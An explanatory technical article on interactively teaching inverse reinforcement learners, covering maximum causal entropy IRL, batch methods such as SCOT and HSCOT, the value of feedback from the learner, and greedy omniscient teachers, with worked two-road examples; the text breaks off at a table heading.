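# Interactive and Iterative Teaching of Inverse Reinforcement Learners

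## How a reward learner is taught one demonstration at a time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, from examples of the agent's behaviour. Most IRL research takes the examples as given and looks for better algorithms to learn from them. Interactive teaching focuses instead on choosing the examples. A teacher who already knows the reward observes how the learner currently behaves, picks the next example accordingly, and repeats this until the learner behaves well enough. The teacher and learner could each be a person or a program, though in most published experiments both are programs.

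According to an overview on the online forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, both to uncover the rewards behind human and animal behaviour and to help an apprentice learn from a demonstrator. Interest in teaching IRL learners grew out of tutoring software. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind systems that train people to drive or perform surgery. Their example is a driving instructor who notices that a student cannot park in reverse and chooses the next exercise accordingly. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, also mention piloting an aeroplane.

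The same question arises when people try to convey their objectives to machines. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but the robot does not initially know it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still describes conveying human intent to autonomous agents as a central challenge. In two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), participants who set out to show a task behaved differently from those who simply did it, and standard IRL algorithms learned better from the demonstrations intended to teach.

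### States, actions, policies and rewards

IRL papers describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car, each small cell of road can be a state, and the actions can be to steer left, steer right or go straight. The reward function assigns each cell a number, such as a small penalty for grass and a large one for a pedestrian.

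The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 three steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for an optimal policy under a known reward.

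Writing down the reward is often the hard part. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh one consideration against another. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even putting a peg in a hole needs a non-trivial reward function when working from camera images.

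To make the problem manageable, most of the work on teaching builds the reward from features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, or of a state and an action together, such as whether the car is on grass. The vector φ(s, a) lists the features, the vector λ gives each of them a weight, and the reward is their weighted sum:

R(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a)

If the task is to learn the reward, and the learner can already observe the features, then all that remains to learn is λ.

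The other quantity that recurs throughout the subject is the feature expectation, μ. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions, and its feature expectation is the discounted total of the features along the way:

μ(ξ) = φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + …

A car that crosses grass on its first and third steps therefore has a grass entry of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 when γ = 0.9. For a policy π starting from state s, μ(π, s) is the average of this total over all the trajectories π might produce. Kamalaruban and colleagues multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average. For the learner described below, this only rescales the learning rate. Without that factor, the value of a policy under weights λ is λ · μ, so two policies with the same feature expectation have the same value for any weights.

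### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from demonstrations to look for reward weights that would explain them. Here, each demonstration is a trajectory that the teacher's policy produces from a chosen starting state. Behavioural cloning, the main alternative, copies the actions directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a car. Cloning trains it to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL tries to identify the features that matter to the driver, which can carry over to other intersections.

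Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved global route quality by 16 to 24%, and they believe it is the largest published real-world application of IRL. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply a related idea to language models. They use expert demonstrations to derive an explicit reward based on a small set of the response's features.

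Demonstrations do not fully determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Gleave and Toyer separate the harmless ambiguities from the others. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is optimal. Other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback within a single MDP leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

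A teacher can help by choosing informative demonstrations, such as one that steers around a pedestrian. A demonstration on an empty road reveals almost nothing about pedestrians, however many times the teacher repeats it. Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited data, comparisons between pairs of trajectories did best. Demonstrations are therefore a reasonable choice when the teacher wants to use few examples, as in interactive teaching.

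### The sequential MCE-IRL learner

A teacher can plan only if it has a model of how the learner responds. The usual model is a version of maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL), which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed. Many policies can match the feature expectations of a set of demonstrations. Of these, MCE-IRL selects the one whose actions are most random, given what the agent knows at each step, so that it assumes no more than the demonstrations support.

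The result is a soft policy, one that takes an action with probability rising exponentially in its estimated long-run value. For given weights λ, three equations define it, known as the soft Bellman equations:

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) )

Q(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the soft long-run value of taking that action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. V(s) is the soft value of state s. An optimal agent would set V(s) to the largest of the Q values, and the logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. Subtracting V(s) in the first equation makes the action probabilities add up to one. Since Q and V depend on each other, the learner computes them by soft value iteration,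 which applies the last two equations repeatedly until the values settle.

If two actions have Q values of 1 and 0, the soft policy takes the better one with probability e / (e + 1), about 0.73. If the values are 2 and 0, the probability rises to 0.88. Scaling up the weights therefore makes a soft policy more likely to choose the better action, while an optimal policy stays the same.

Gleave and Toyer value this randomness because it lets the model treat a demonstrator's poor choices as occasional mistakes and gives every demonstration a nonzero probability. Economists reach the same formula from a different assumption. In the models Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose their best option, but their choices look random to an observer who sees only part of what they see.

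The original MCE-IRL algorithm works on a whole collection of demonstrations at once and takes many gradient steps. The sequential version takes a single step for each demonstration. At round t the learner has weights λₜ and the soft policy πₜ that goes with them. It receives a demonstration ξₜ that begins in state s₀, and updates as follows:

λₜ₊₁ = Π[ λₜ − ηₜ ( μ(πₜ, s₀) − μ(ξₜ) ) ]

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. The projection Π shrinks the new weight vector to length z if it is longer than z, a large fixed bound. The learner then runs soft value iteration again with the new weights to get its next policy. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, Kamalaruban and colleagues keep the same rule but replace the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to λ.

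The learner compares the feature totals in the demonstration with those its own policy would collect on average from the same starting state. If the demonstration crosses less grass than the policy would, for example, the learner lowers its weight on grass, and it raises the weight of any feature the demonstration contains more of. Weights stay the same where the totals match, so a demonstration that matches what the learner already does has no effect.

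The same step also makes the demonstration more probable under the learner's policy, and the reason is easiest to see when each action has a certain outcome. The logarithm of the probability of one action is Q − V, and Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the V of the next state. Discounting these logarithms and adding them up along the trajectory makes the V of every later state appear twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so that they cancel. What is left is

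λ · μ(ξ) − V(s₀)

The first term changes with λ at the rate μ(ξ). The second changes at the rate μ(π, s₀), which Gleave and Toyer derive from the soft Bellman equations, as do Kamalaruban and colleagues. The gradient of the discounted log-likelihood is therefore μ(ξ) − μ(π, s₀), the direction in which the learner moves. A small enough step in that direction raises the likelihood of the teacher's demonstration, as long as the projection does not alter the step, but a very large step could overshoot.

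When actions have uncertain outcomes, the cancellation holds only on average, and one demonstration gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient. If the car skids onto the grass by bad luck, the demonstration can raise the weight on grass even though the teacher was steering away from it. These errors average out when demonstrations are drawn at random from the teacher's policy. *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, shows that the expected step then equals the full gradient.

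### The teaching loop and its goals

The teacher knows the whole MDP, including the reward. The learner knows everything except the reward. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher observes the learner's current policy, or an estimate of it.
2. The teacher picks a starting state and provides a demonstration from it.
3. The learner updates its weights and its policy.

Methods differ greatly in how well they carry out the first step, observing the learner. An omniscient teacher can read the learner's weights and calculate how each possible demonstration would change them, while a blackbox teacher has to estimate the learner's policy by testing it. A teacher that prepares a fixed batch of demonstrations in advance doesn't observe the learner at all. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same loop but widens the class of learners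 to any that take a projected gradient step on the negative log-likelihood of each demonstration.

In the second step, the teacher must choose a possible starting state and run its own policy from there, so it cannot invent whatever trajectory would move the weights most conveniently. If the policy can produce several trajectories from the same start, Kamalaruban and colleagues let the teacher choose among them. Apart from that choice, the teacher controls only where each demonstration begins. This is still more control than the human has in the related problem studied in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), where a person gives a demonstration each time the agent does something surprising.

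Kamalaruban and colleagues define two goals for the end of teaching, each with a tolerance ε that the teacher sets beforehand. The first is for the expected reward of the learner's policy, measured with the true reward function, to be within ε of the teacher's. The second is for the learner to behave similarly to the teacher. They compare behaviour using each policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The total variation distance between the two measures, which they calculate by summing the absolute differences over all pairs, must be at most ε.

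Matching the teacher's behaviour is a more demanding goal than matching its expected reward. The gap in expected reward is at most the distance in behaviour times the largest possible reward, divided by 1 − γ, so a learner that behaves almost exactly like the teacher also earns almost the same reward. With γ = 0.9, the division makes the bound ten times larger, so the behaviour may have to match quite closely before the bound is useful. But a learner can earn the same reward as the teacher while behaving quite differently, for example by always taking the left of two equally good lanes when the teacher takes the right.

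Because the weights λ determine the learner's policy, a teacher can also steer the learner towards target weights λ*, chosen so that the resulting soft policy performs about as well as the teacher's own. λ* can differ from the weights in the true reward function. The teacher acts optimally but the learner follows a soft policy, so the true weights may leave the learner's actions more random than the teacher wants.

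Teaching effort is measured by the number of demonstrations the teacher needs to reach the goal. Zayanov and colleagues likewise count the rounds it takes to bring the gap in value below a threshold. This is a natural measure when demonstrations are expensive, as they would be in surgical training, but it treats a long demonstration the same as a short one and excludes the effort of finding out what the learner currently does.

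### A learner with two roads

A small example with two roads, each one step long, makes the update easy to follow by hand. Road A has grass beside it, and road B has a pedestrian on it. On each road the learner chooses between a right action, which avoids the hazard, and a wrong one. The right action has the feature vector x_A = (1, 0) on road A and x_B = (0, 1) on road B. The wrong action has the feature vector (0, 0) on both. The first entry of λ is then the weight on keeping off the grass, and the second is the weight on keeping clear of pedestrians.

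Because each road ends after one action, there is no future value to add. On road i the right action has a Q value of λ · x_i and the wrong action has a Q value of 0. The soft policy then takes the right action with probability

σ(λ · x_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · x_i))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when its input is zero. The learner's feature expectation on road i is σ(λ · x_i) x_i. A demonstration always shows the right action, so its feature expectation is x_i. Putting both into the update rule, with the bound z large enough to ignore, gives

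λ ← λ + η (1 − σ(λ · x_i)) x_i

A learner with λ = (0, 1) and a learning rate of η = 1 is indifferent to grass and somewhat inclined to avoid pedestrians. It acts correctly with probability σ(0) = 0.50 on road A and σ(1) = 0.73 on road B. The teacher shows road A. The learner's shortfall there is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the first weight rises by 0.50 to give (0.5, 1). The probability of acting correctly rises to σ(0.5) = 0.62 on road A but stays at 0.73 on road B, because the two roads have no features in common.

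To relate this to the first teaching goal, suppose the learner starts on either road with equal probability, and the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action earns 0. The teacher always earns 1. The learner's average reward rises from 0.62 before the demonstration to 0.68 after it, so one demonstration cuts the gap between them from 0.38 to 0.32.

Showing road A a second time would raise the first weight by only 0.38, to 0.88, and the chance of acting correctly there to 0.71. Each repetition adds less than the one before because the step shrinks with the learner's shortfall. But the step never reaches zero, and no demonstration in this example can lower a weight, so a teacher aiming for particular weights could push the learner past them and be unable to bring it back.

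## Batch teaching sets compared with adaptive sequences

The learner on the two roads takes a small step after each demonstration, so a teacher has reason to show it the same road again. Earlier work on teaching IRL learners assumed a learner that treats every demonstrated action as a permanent fact about the reward. A teacher can choose the whole batch of demonstrations for such a learner before teaching starts.

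### Each demonstrated action as a constraint

If an optimal teacher takes action a in state s, the learner can conclude that a is at least as good there as any alternative b. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectation of taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy afterwards. The long-run value of the action is λ · μ(s, a), so the conclusion becomes a condition on the weights:

λ · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0 for every action b

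Each of these inequalities restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. A demonstration with many steps produces many half-spaces, and the learner keeps only the weights that lie in all of them.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) defines the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of all weights under which that policy is optimal. Its example is a grid of two rows and three columns, with the goal in the top left corner, a grey cell beside it, and white cells elsewhere. From the top right corner, the direct route crosses the grey cell and takes two moves, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. Two inequalities define the class for the policy that takes the detour. First, with γ = 0.9, the penalty for grey must be at least 1 + γ² + γ³ = 2.539 times the penalty for white.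 Second, white must have a weight of zero or less, since otherwise the agent would do better to wander and never reach the goal.

A single demonstration from the top right corner establishes both of them. Brown and Niekum contrast it with a less informative demonstration, which shows only that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white. A learner that saw only the less informative one could still believe that the two colours are equally bad, and would then cut through the grey cell. Both demonstrations follow the same optimal policy and differ only in where they begin.

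### Choosing a small batch

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measure the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the weight region that satisfies all the inequality constraints so far. They estimate this volume by drawing random weight vectors from a bounded box and counting how many fall in the region. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that shrinks the estimate most. Because a demonstration never rules out more weights later in the sequence than it would earlier, a general theorem guarantees that, for a deterministic teaching policy, the greedy batch removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best batch of the same size would remove.

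The method was tested on four navigation tasks, using two small maps with three features. On two of the tasks, the algorithm chose a single demonstration, which started where two routes to the goal were almost equally good. With random starting points, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform similarly on those tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. In a separate study, written guidance explaining the idea behind the algorithm led human teachers recruited online to choose more informative demonstrations.

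However, volume can be a misleading target. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the constraints force their values to be equal, which leaves a flat region with no volume. The algorithm then stops as if the learner were certain, although many rewards may still satisfy the constraints. Brown and Niekum also point out that a small volume does not guarantee a good policy, so the stopping threshold would need careful tuning for every task.

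Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does without volume. It treats teaching as a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to include every item on a list using as few groups of items as possible. Here the items are half-spaces, and each demonstration provides a group of them. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and the feature expectation μ(s, a) of every action in every state.
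2. List the half-spaces that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class, and remove any that the others already imply.
3. Generate candidate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and work out which half-spaces each one provides.
4. Add the candidate that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, and the learner then fitted the most likely reward.

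| Method | Average number of pairs | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | negligible |

The volume method chose the smallest batches because it stopped too early. The comparison with random pairs is more informative about selection, since the batches were almost the same size and SCOT still left far fewer mistakes. Lost reward differed less in absolute terms, at 0.001 for SCOT and 0.015 for random pairs, so many of the random batches' mistakes must have reduced the reward only slightly.

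Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest possible batch, but that guarantee applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. The standard guarantee for covering everything is weaker. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, cite the classical result that a greedy cover is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest one. With 20 half-spaces, that allows a batch up to about four times the necessary size.

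### Several environments and kinds of feedback

Feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so in July 2026 Larian and colleagues extended SCOT to teach across several environments. They call their method Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT).

HSCOT also accepts more kinds of feedback. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory the learner has produced, or stop the learner partway through one. When the teacher makes no mistakes, all four kinds of feedback reduce to inequalities in which one trajectory's feature total is worth at least as much as another's. HSCOT can therefore pool the inequalities from every training environment into one list. It greedily picks environments until together they can produce every inequality on the list, then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the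 same way.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two families of small grids, GridWorld and LavaMiniGrid. In LavaMiniGrid, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Each family had 50 environments that shared a reward but differed in layout, and ten of them were kept out of teaching to test the learners. The baseline teacher made the same number of queries but spread them at random. On the ten test environments, learners taught with HSCOT lost no reward in GridWorld and almost none in LavaMiniGrid, while randomly taught learners lost some in every case. When teaching with demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments in GridWorld and 5.5 in LavaMiniGrid, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for the baseline.

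HSCOT also covered every inequality on its list, but its stopping rule guarantees this, so the lost reward is better evidence. Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback. They required 12 environments in LavaMiniGrid, and a map of the individual environments there still shows an average loss of 0.188, compared with zero for the other three kinds. Random querying is an easy baseline to beat. A teacher that picked environments at random but chose carefully within them would have separated the benefits of the two stages.

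### What a gradient learner does with a batch

Brown and Niekum prove their guarantee only for learners that enforce every half-space. They show that three standard methods, Bayesian IRL, policy matching and maximum likelihood IRL, do so if the learner assumes the demonstrations contain no errors. Research on teaching classification often makes a similar assumption, that learners immediately discard any hypothesis that conflicts with an example. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) found that teaching based on this assumption can be brittle in practice.

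The sequential MCE-IRL learner stores only its current weights, not a list of constraints. For the two roads, the smallest complete batch is one demonstration on road A and one on road B, which imply that the first and second weights, respectively, are at least zero. The learner's starting weights of (0, 1) already satisfy both inequalities, but its average reward is still 0.38 below the teacher's.

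The half-spaces do not capture this gap because their boundaries all pass through the origin, so they constrain the direction of λ but not its length, which affects how a soft policy acts. With weights (0.1, 0.1), an optimal agent would always act correctly on both roads, while a soft one does so only 52% of the time. Repeated demonstrations close the gap by making the weights larger.

The two-road learner needs 17 demonstrations to bring the gap in average reward below 0.1, even with the best split of ten on road A and seven on road B. A learner that enforces constraints needs only the original two and would gain nothing from the other 15.

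Brown and Niekum propose the minimum teaching set size as a measure of how hard a task is to teach. This size depends on the environment and the teacher's policy. The number of teaching steps also depends on the learner's starting weights, its learning rate and the tolerance the teacher sets, so a task with a small teaching set can still take many steps. The smallest possible number of steps is sometimes called the iterative teaching dimension.

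Some gradient learners benefit from a batch. Cakmak and Lopes used one in their tests, but it fits its weights to the whole collection of demonstrations. Such a learner can revisit the same examples as often as it needs, so the teacher does not have to repeat them.

### Order, repetition and feedback

Kamalaruban and colleagues describe both earlier algorithms as non-interactive because the teacher receives no feedback from the learner. Zayanov and colleagues note that neither algorithm specifies the order of the demonstrations, which could matter if the learner cannot process the whole batch at once.

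The word "interactive" covers both of these differences. An interactive teacher provides an ordered sequence of demonstrations, possibly with repeats, and chooses each one in response to the learner. But a teacher could also prepare such a sequence in advance, without ever observing the learner.

Order can change the result even when the demonstrations are the same. Suppose a third road, C, has both grass and a pedestrian, and the right action there has the feature vector (1, 1). If the learner starts with weights (0, 1), a demonstration on road A followed by one on road C moves them to (0.68, 1.18), while the reverse order moves them to (0.70, 1.27). With only roads A and B, the final weights would depend on how many times each road was demonstrated, but not on the order.

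Feedback is harder to justify when the teacher knows the learner's starting weights, features, learning rates and update rule, and the update is deterministic. The sequential MCE-IRL learner fits this description. It calculates its average feature totals exactly instead of sampling them, so the same demonstration from the same weights always produces the same new weights.

Such a teacher can simulate the learner. It chooses the first demonstration, calculates the resulting weights, chooses the second demonstration for those weights, and continues until the simulated learner reaches the goal. It then gives the finished list to the real learner, whose weights match the simulated ones in every round. Observing the real weights would therefore never have changed the teacher's choices, so for any rule that selects demonstrations using feedback, some fixed sequence works exactly as well.

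Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) made this argument about an earlier gradient learner in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*. They define the adaptivity gain as the speed-up a teacher achieves by observing the learner's current state, and the gain is zero for that learner.

Randomness in the environment complicates the argument slightly. If the teacher's car might skid, the teacher cannot know its own trajectory in advance, so it cannot write out the full sequence. But it can observe the trajectory after each demonstration, add it to the simulation, and continue, still without observing the learner.

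When a fully informed teacher does better than a batch, the improvement comes from ordering and repeating demonstrations to suit that particular learner. Experiments that compare an adaptive teacher with SCOT, including those in the driving simulator, therefore cannot isolate the value of feedback unless they also include a sequence prepared by simulating the learner.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

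The simulation works only if the teacher's model of the learner is right. Suppose the teacher assumes that the two-road learner starts at (0, 1) and prepares the 17 demonstrations described above, but the learner really starts at (−2, 1), with a strong tendency to drive on the grass. The sequence ends with a gap of 0.11, just short of the goal. Without checking the learner, the teacher cannot detect this. If it did check, it could fix the problem with two more demonstrations on road A. The error is small here because the learner takes larger steps when it is further behind, which partly makes up for the teacher's mistake.

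Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, analyse the cost of a wrong model in a simpler setting. Their learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution from a series of numbers. It starts with a prior estimate m₀ and combines it with each new example x:

m₁ = (τ₀ m₀ + τ x) / (τ₀ + τ)

Here τ₀ is the learner's confidence in its prior estimate and τ is the weight it gives to an example. A teacher that knows m₀ and τ₀ can solve this equation for the x that makes m₁ equal the target. If both weights are 1, the prior estimate is 2 and the target is 5, the teacher shows the number 8. The learner averages 2 and 8 and reaches 5 after one example.

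If the learner's prior estimate is actually 3, the same example takes it to 5.5. The teacher believes the lesson is over and shows 5 from then on. The error after n examples is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Melo and colleagues find the same pattern when the teacher is wrong about the learner's confidence or its learning algorithm.

In the interactive version, the teacher asks for the learner's current estimate before choosing each example. In the case above, the learner would answer 5.5, and the teacher would then give 4 as the next example, which brings the estimate to exactly 5. Correcting the estimate in one step requires that the learner's answer is accurate and that the teacher has the correct value for the learner's confidence. Melo and colleagues show that even when answers are noisy and the teacher assumes the wrong learning algorithm, the expected error falls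 faster than it does without questions. In one of their simulations, four examples with questions achieved the same error as 20 without.

In another experiment, 62 engineering students estimated the average rent in an unnamed American city, seeing an example rent after each guess. The first group was taught interactively, with examples based on each student's latest guess. The second group received random examples. For the third group, the teacher estimated each student's prior from the first three guesses and ignored the rest. The interactive group had significantly lower errors than the other two after 8 rounds and again after 30. The third group's results were closer to those of the random group than to those of the interactive group.

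The experiment supports using feedback to teach people, whose learning rule no teacher knows exactly. But the teacher in the experiment could make up almost any rent, including extreme ones to counteract a student's error. An IRL teacher can show only what its own policy would do, so it may discover a mistake but have no demonstration that corrects it efficiently.

### Feedback for learners that enforce constraints

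Feedback can also help when the learner discards every hypothesis inconsistent with the examples. The learner uses one of the remaining hypotheses at a time, and the set of those that remain is called its version space. Chen and colleagues studied when a teacher benefits from seeing which hypothesis the learner is using, assuming the teacher knows the learner's initial hypothesis and its preferences among the alternatives.

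If a learner's preferences among hypotheses never depend on its current hypothesis, feedback provably adds nothing in the worst case. Feedback can help only if the preferences are local, meaning that they depend on the current hypothesis, and include ties, so that the teacher cannot predict which of several equally preferred hypotheses the learner will move to.

The second condition connects this result to the simulation argument. A gradient learner's next weights depend on its current ones, but without ties, the update determines them uniquely, so a fully informed teacher doesn't need to observe the learner. Like ties, uncertainty about the starting weights or the learning rate creates a need for feedback, because the teacher can't tell which of several possible next states the learner will reach.

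Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of adaptive teaching in a task where the learner must find one or two hidden rectangles on a grid. In each round, the teacher reveals whether a cell lies inside a rectangle. The hardest case is a learner that believes there are two rectangles when there is only one. If its initial rectangles contain n cells, the best fixed sequence can need at least on the order of n / log n times as many examples as the best adaptive one. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) also obtain better guarantees for interactive teaching when the learner prefers hypotheses close to its current one.

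People seem to learn this task in a similarly local way. In a test with 215 participants, those who had drawn two rectangles kept two in 89% of cases where one would also have fitted the new evidence. But the interface let them drag the edges of their rectangles, which may have encouraged small changes. Chen and colleagues then taught 200 people on an 8 × 8 grid. The adaptive teacher needed fewer examples than a set-cover teacher or a random one, and its advantage was large when participants had to go from two rectangles to one. When the target was two rectangles, at most 12 examples were enough to determine their positions, and the set-cover teacher, which received no feedback, did almost as well.

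## The omniscient teacher

An omniscient teacher can calculate how each available example would change the learner's weights, but it needs a rule for choosing among them. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) proposed a greedy rule for regression and classification in *Iterative Machine Teaching*. In each round, the teacher picks the example that will leave the learner's weights closest to the target weights after that one step. Kamalaruban and colleagues later adapted this rule to IRL.

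### Difficulty and usefulness

In regression and classification, an example is an input x with a label y. The learner predicts the label from the weighted sum λ · x, and a loss function measures its error. After each example the learner changes its weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on that example. The squared distance to the target weights λ* after the step is then

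‖λₜ₊₁ − λ*‖² = ‖λₜ − λ*‖² + η² ‖g‖² − 2η (λₜ − λ*) · g

The first term on the right is the current squared distance, which no choice of example can affect. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example. For logistic regression with inputs of length 1, it is the square of the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label, so an example becomes easier as the learner improves. They call (λₜ − λ*) · g the example's usefulness, which is large when the step points towards the target. The greedy teacher picks the example with the lowest value of

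η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

This value is at least −‖λₜ − λ*‖². An example that attained this bound would take the learner to the target in one step.

The two-road learner's update is a gradient step for logistic regression, so the same quantities apply to it. Suppose the target weights are (2.2, 2.2), which make the soft policy act correctly 90% of the time on each road. For a learner with weights (0, 1) and a learning rate of 1, the two possible demonstrations compare as follows.

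| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's shortfall | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Difficulty | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Usefulness | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Change in squared distance | −1.95 | −0.57 |

The greedy teacher shows road A three times before road B becomes the better choice, then alternates between them for several rounds. It brings the gap in average reward below 0.1 after 17 demonstrations. The best split of demonstrations between the two roads also takes 17.

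### Easy examples first, or hard ones

Liu and colleagues expect the greedy teacher to choose easy examples early and hard ones late. The rule multiplies difficulty by η² and usefulness by 2η, so a large learning rate gives difficulty more weight relative to usefulness, and learners often start with a large rate and reduce it. Even at a fixed rate, gradients are usually large at the start, and the difficulty term dominates because it squares them. Near the target, gradients are small, so usefulness matters more, and the most useful examples are likely to be hard. When Liu and colleagues taught a classifier to distinguish handwritten digits, the teacher did move from easy digits to hard ones.

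The formula does not guarantee this order, however. The penalty for difficulty is small when the step is short compared with the remaining distance. On the two roads, the step is 0.5 and the distance is 2.5, so the teacher begins with the harder road.

The later paper *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) drops the penalty and teaches learners that adjust a whole function instead of a fixed list of weights. Its greedy teacher picks the input where the learner's output is furthest from the target's. This teacher has to track the learner's current function but does not need to know the learning rate or the loss function. The paper's upper bound on the number of examples is lower for this teacher than for a random one.

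Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, apply the same idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their teacher selects the training examples on which the model's output is most wrong. In one test they pretrained a vision model in four ways, then scored it on dividing images into labelled regions. Training on all the data took 1,234 minutes and scored 51.9. The other three methods used subsets of the data, enlarged and refreshed on the same schedule, and took between 966 and 995 minutes. A random subset scored 45.3. Strictly choosing the hardest examples scored higher, at 49.5, but drawing examples at random with a preference for hard ones scored 52.2.

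Evidence on the opposite order is also mixed. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, report that structured teaching orders clearly benefit animals and people, but describe the machine learning results as sparse and less conclusive.

### Guarantees for the greedy teacher

Liu and colleagues introduced the iterative teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples needed to bring a learner to its target. It depends on the learning algorithm as well as the model, so logistic regression can have one value with gradient descent and another with a different optimiser. Some papers also use the term for the number of examples a particular teacher needs.

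Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy teacher never falls behind a random one under a condition called teaching monotonicity. The condition concerns two copies of the learner, the first at least as close to the target as the second. If each copy receives its best possible next example, the first must still be at least as close as the second afterwards. The greedy teacher's learner is at least as close to the target as the random teacher's after one example, and monotonicity keeps it so in every later round. Liu and colleagues show that the condition holds for squared-error loss when the teacher can use any input up to a fixed length.

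Another theorem gives the speed of teaching when the teacher can invent its own inputs. Such a teacher can choose x = c(λₜ − λ*), an input that points along the line between the current weights and the target. The gradient is then bx, where b is the derivative of the loss with respect to the learner's prediction, so the weights move along that line:

λₜ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − ηbc)(λₜ − λ*)

Suppose the teacher can always choose c and the label so that bc lies between some positive number ν and 1/η. Each example then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ην. The greedy choice is at least as good as this one, so the number of examples it needs to bring the distance down to ε is at most

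log( ‖λ₁ − λ*‖ / ε ) / log( 1 / (1 − ην) )

rounded up. This is of order log(1/ε), which grows very slowly as the tolerance shrinks. If each example removes 10% of the distance, 44 examples reduce it to a hundredth of its original size and another 44 reduce it to a ten-thousandth. The bound holds with certainty, unlike the usual bounds for randomly drawn examples, which hold only with high probability.

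### What the teacher can supply

Few real teachers can invent any input they like. Liu and colleagues consider four kinds of teacher, each more restricted than the one before.

| What the teacher can supply | Guarantee |
|---|---|
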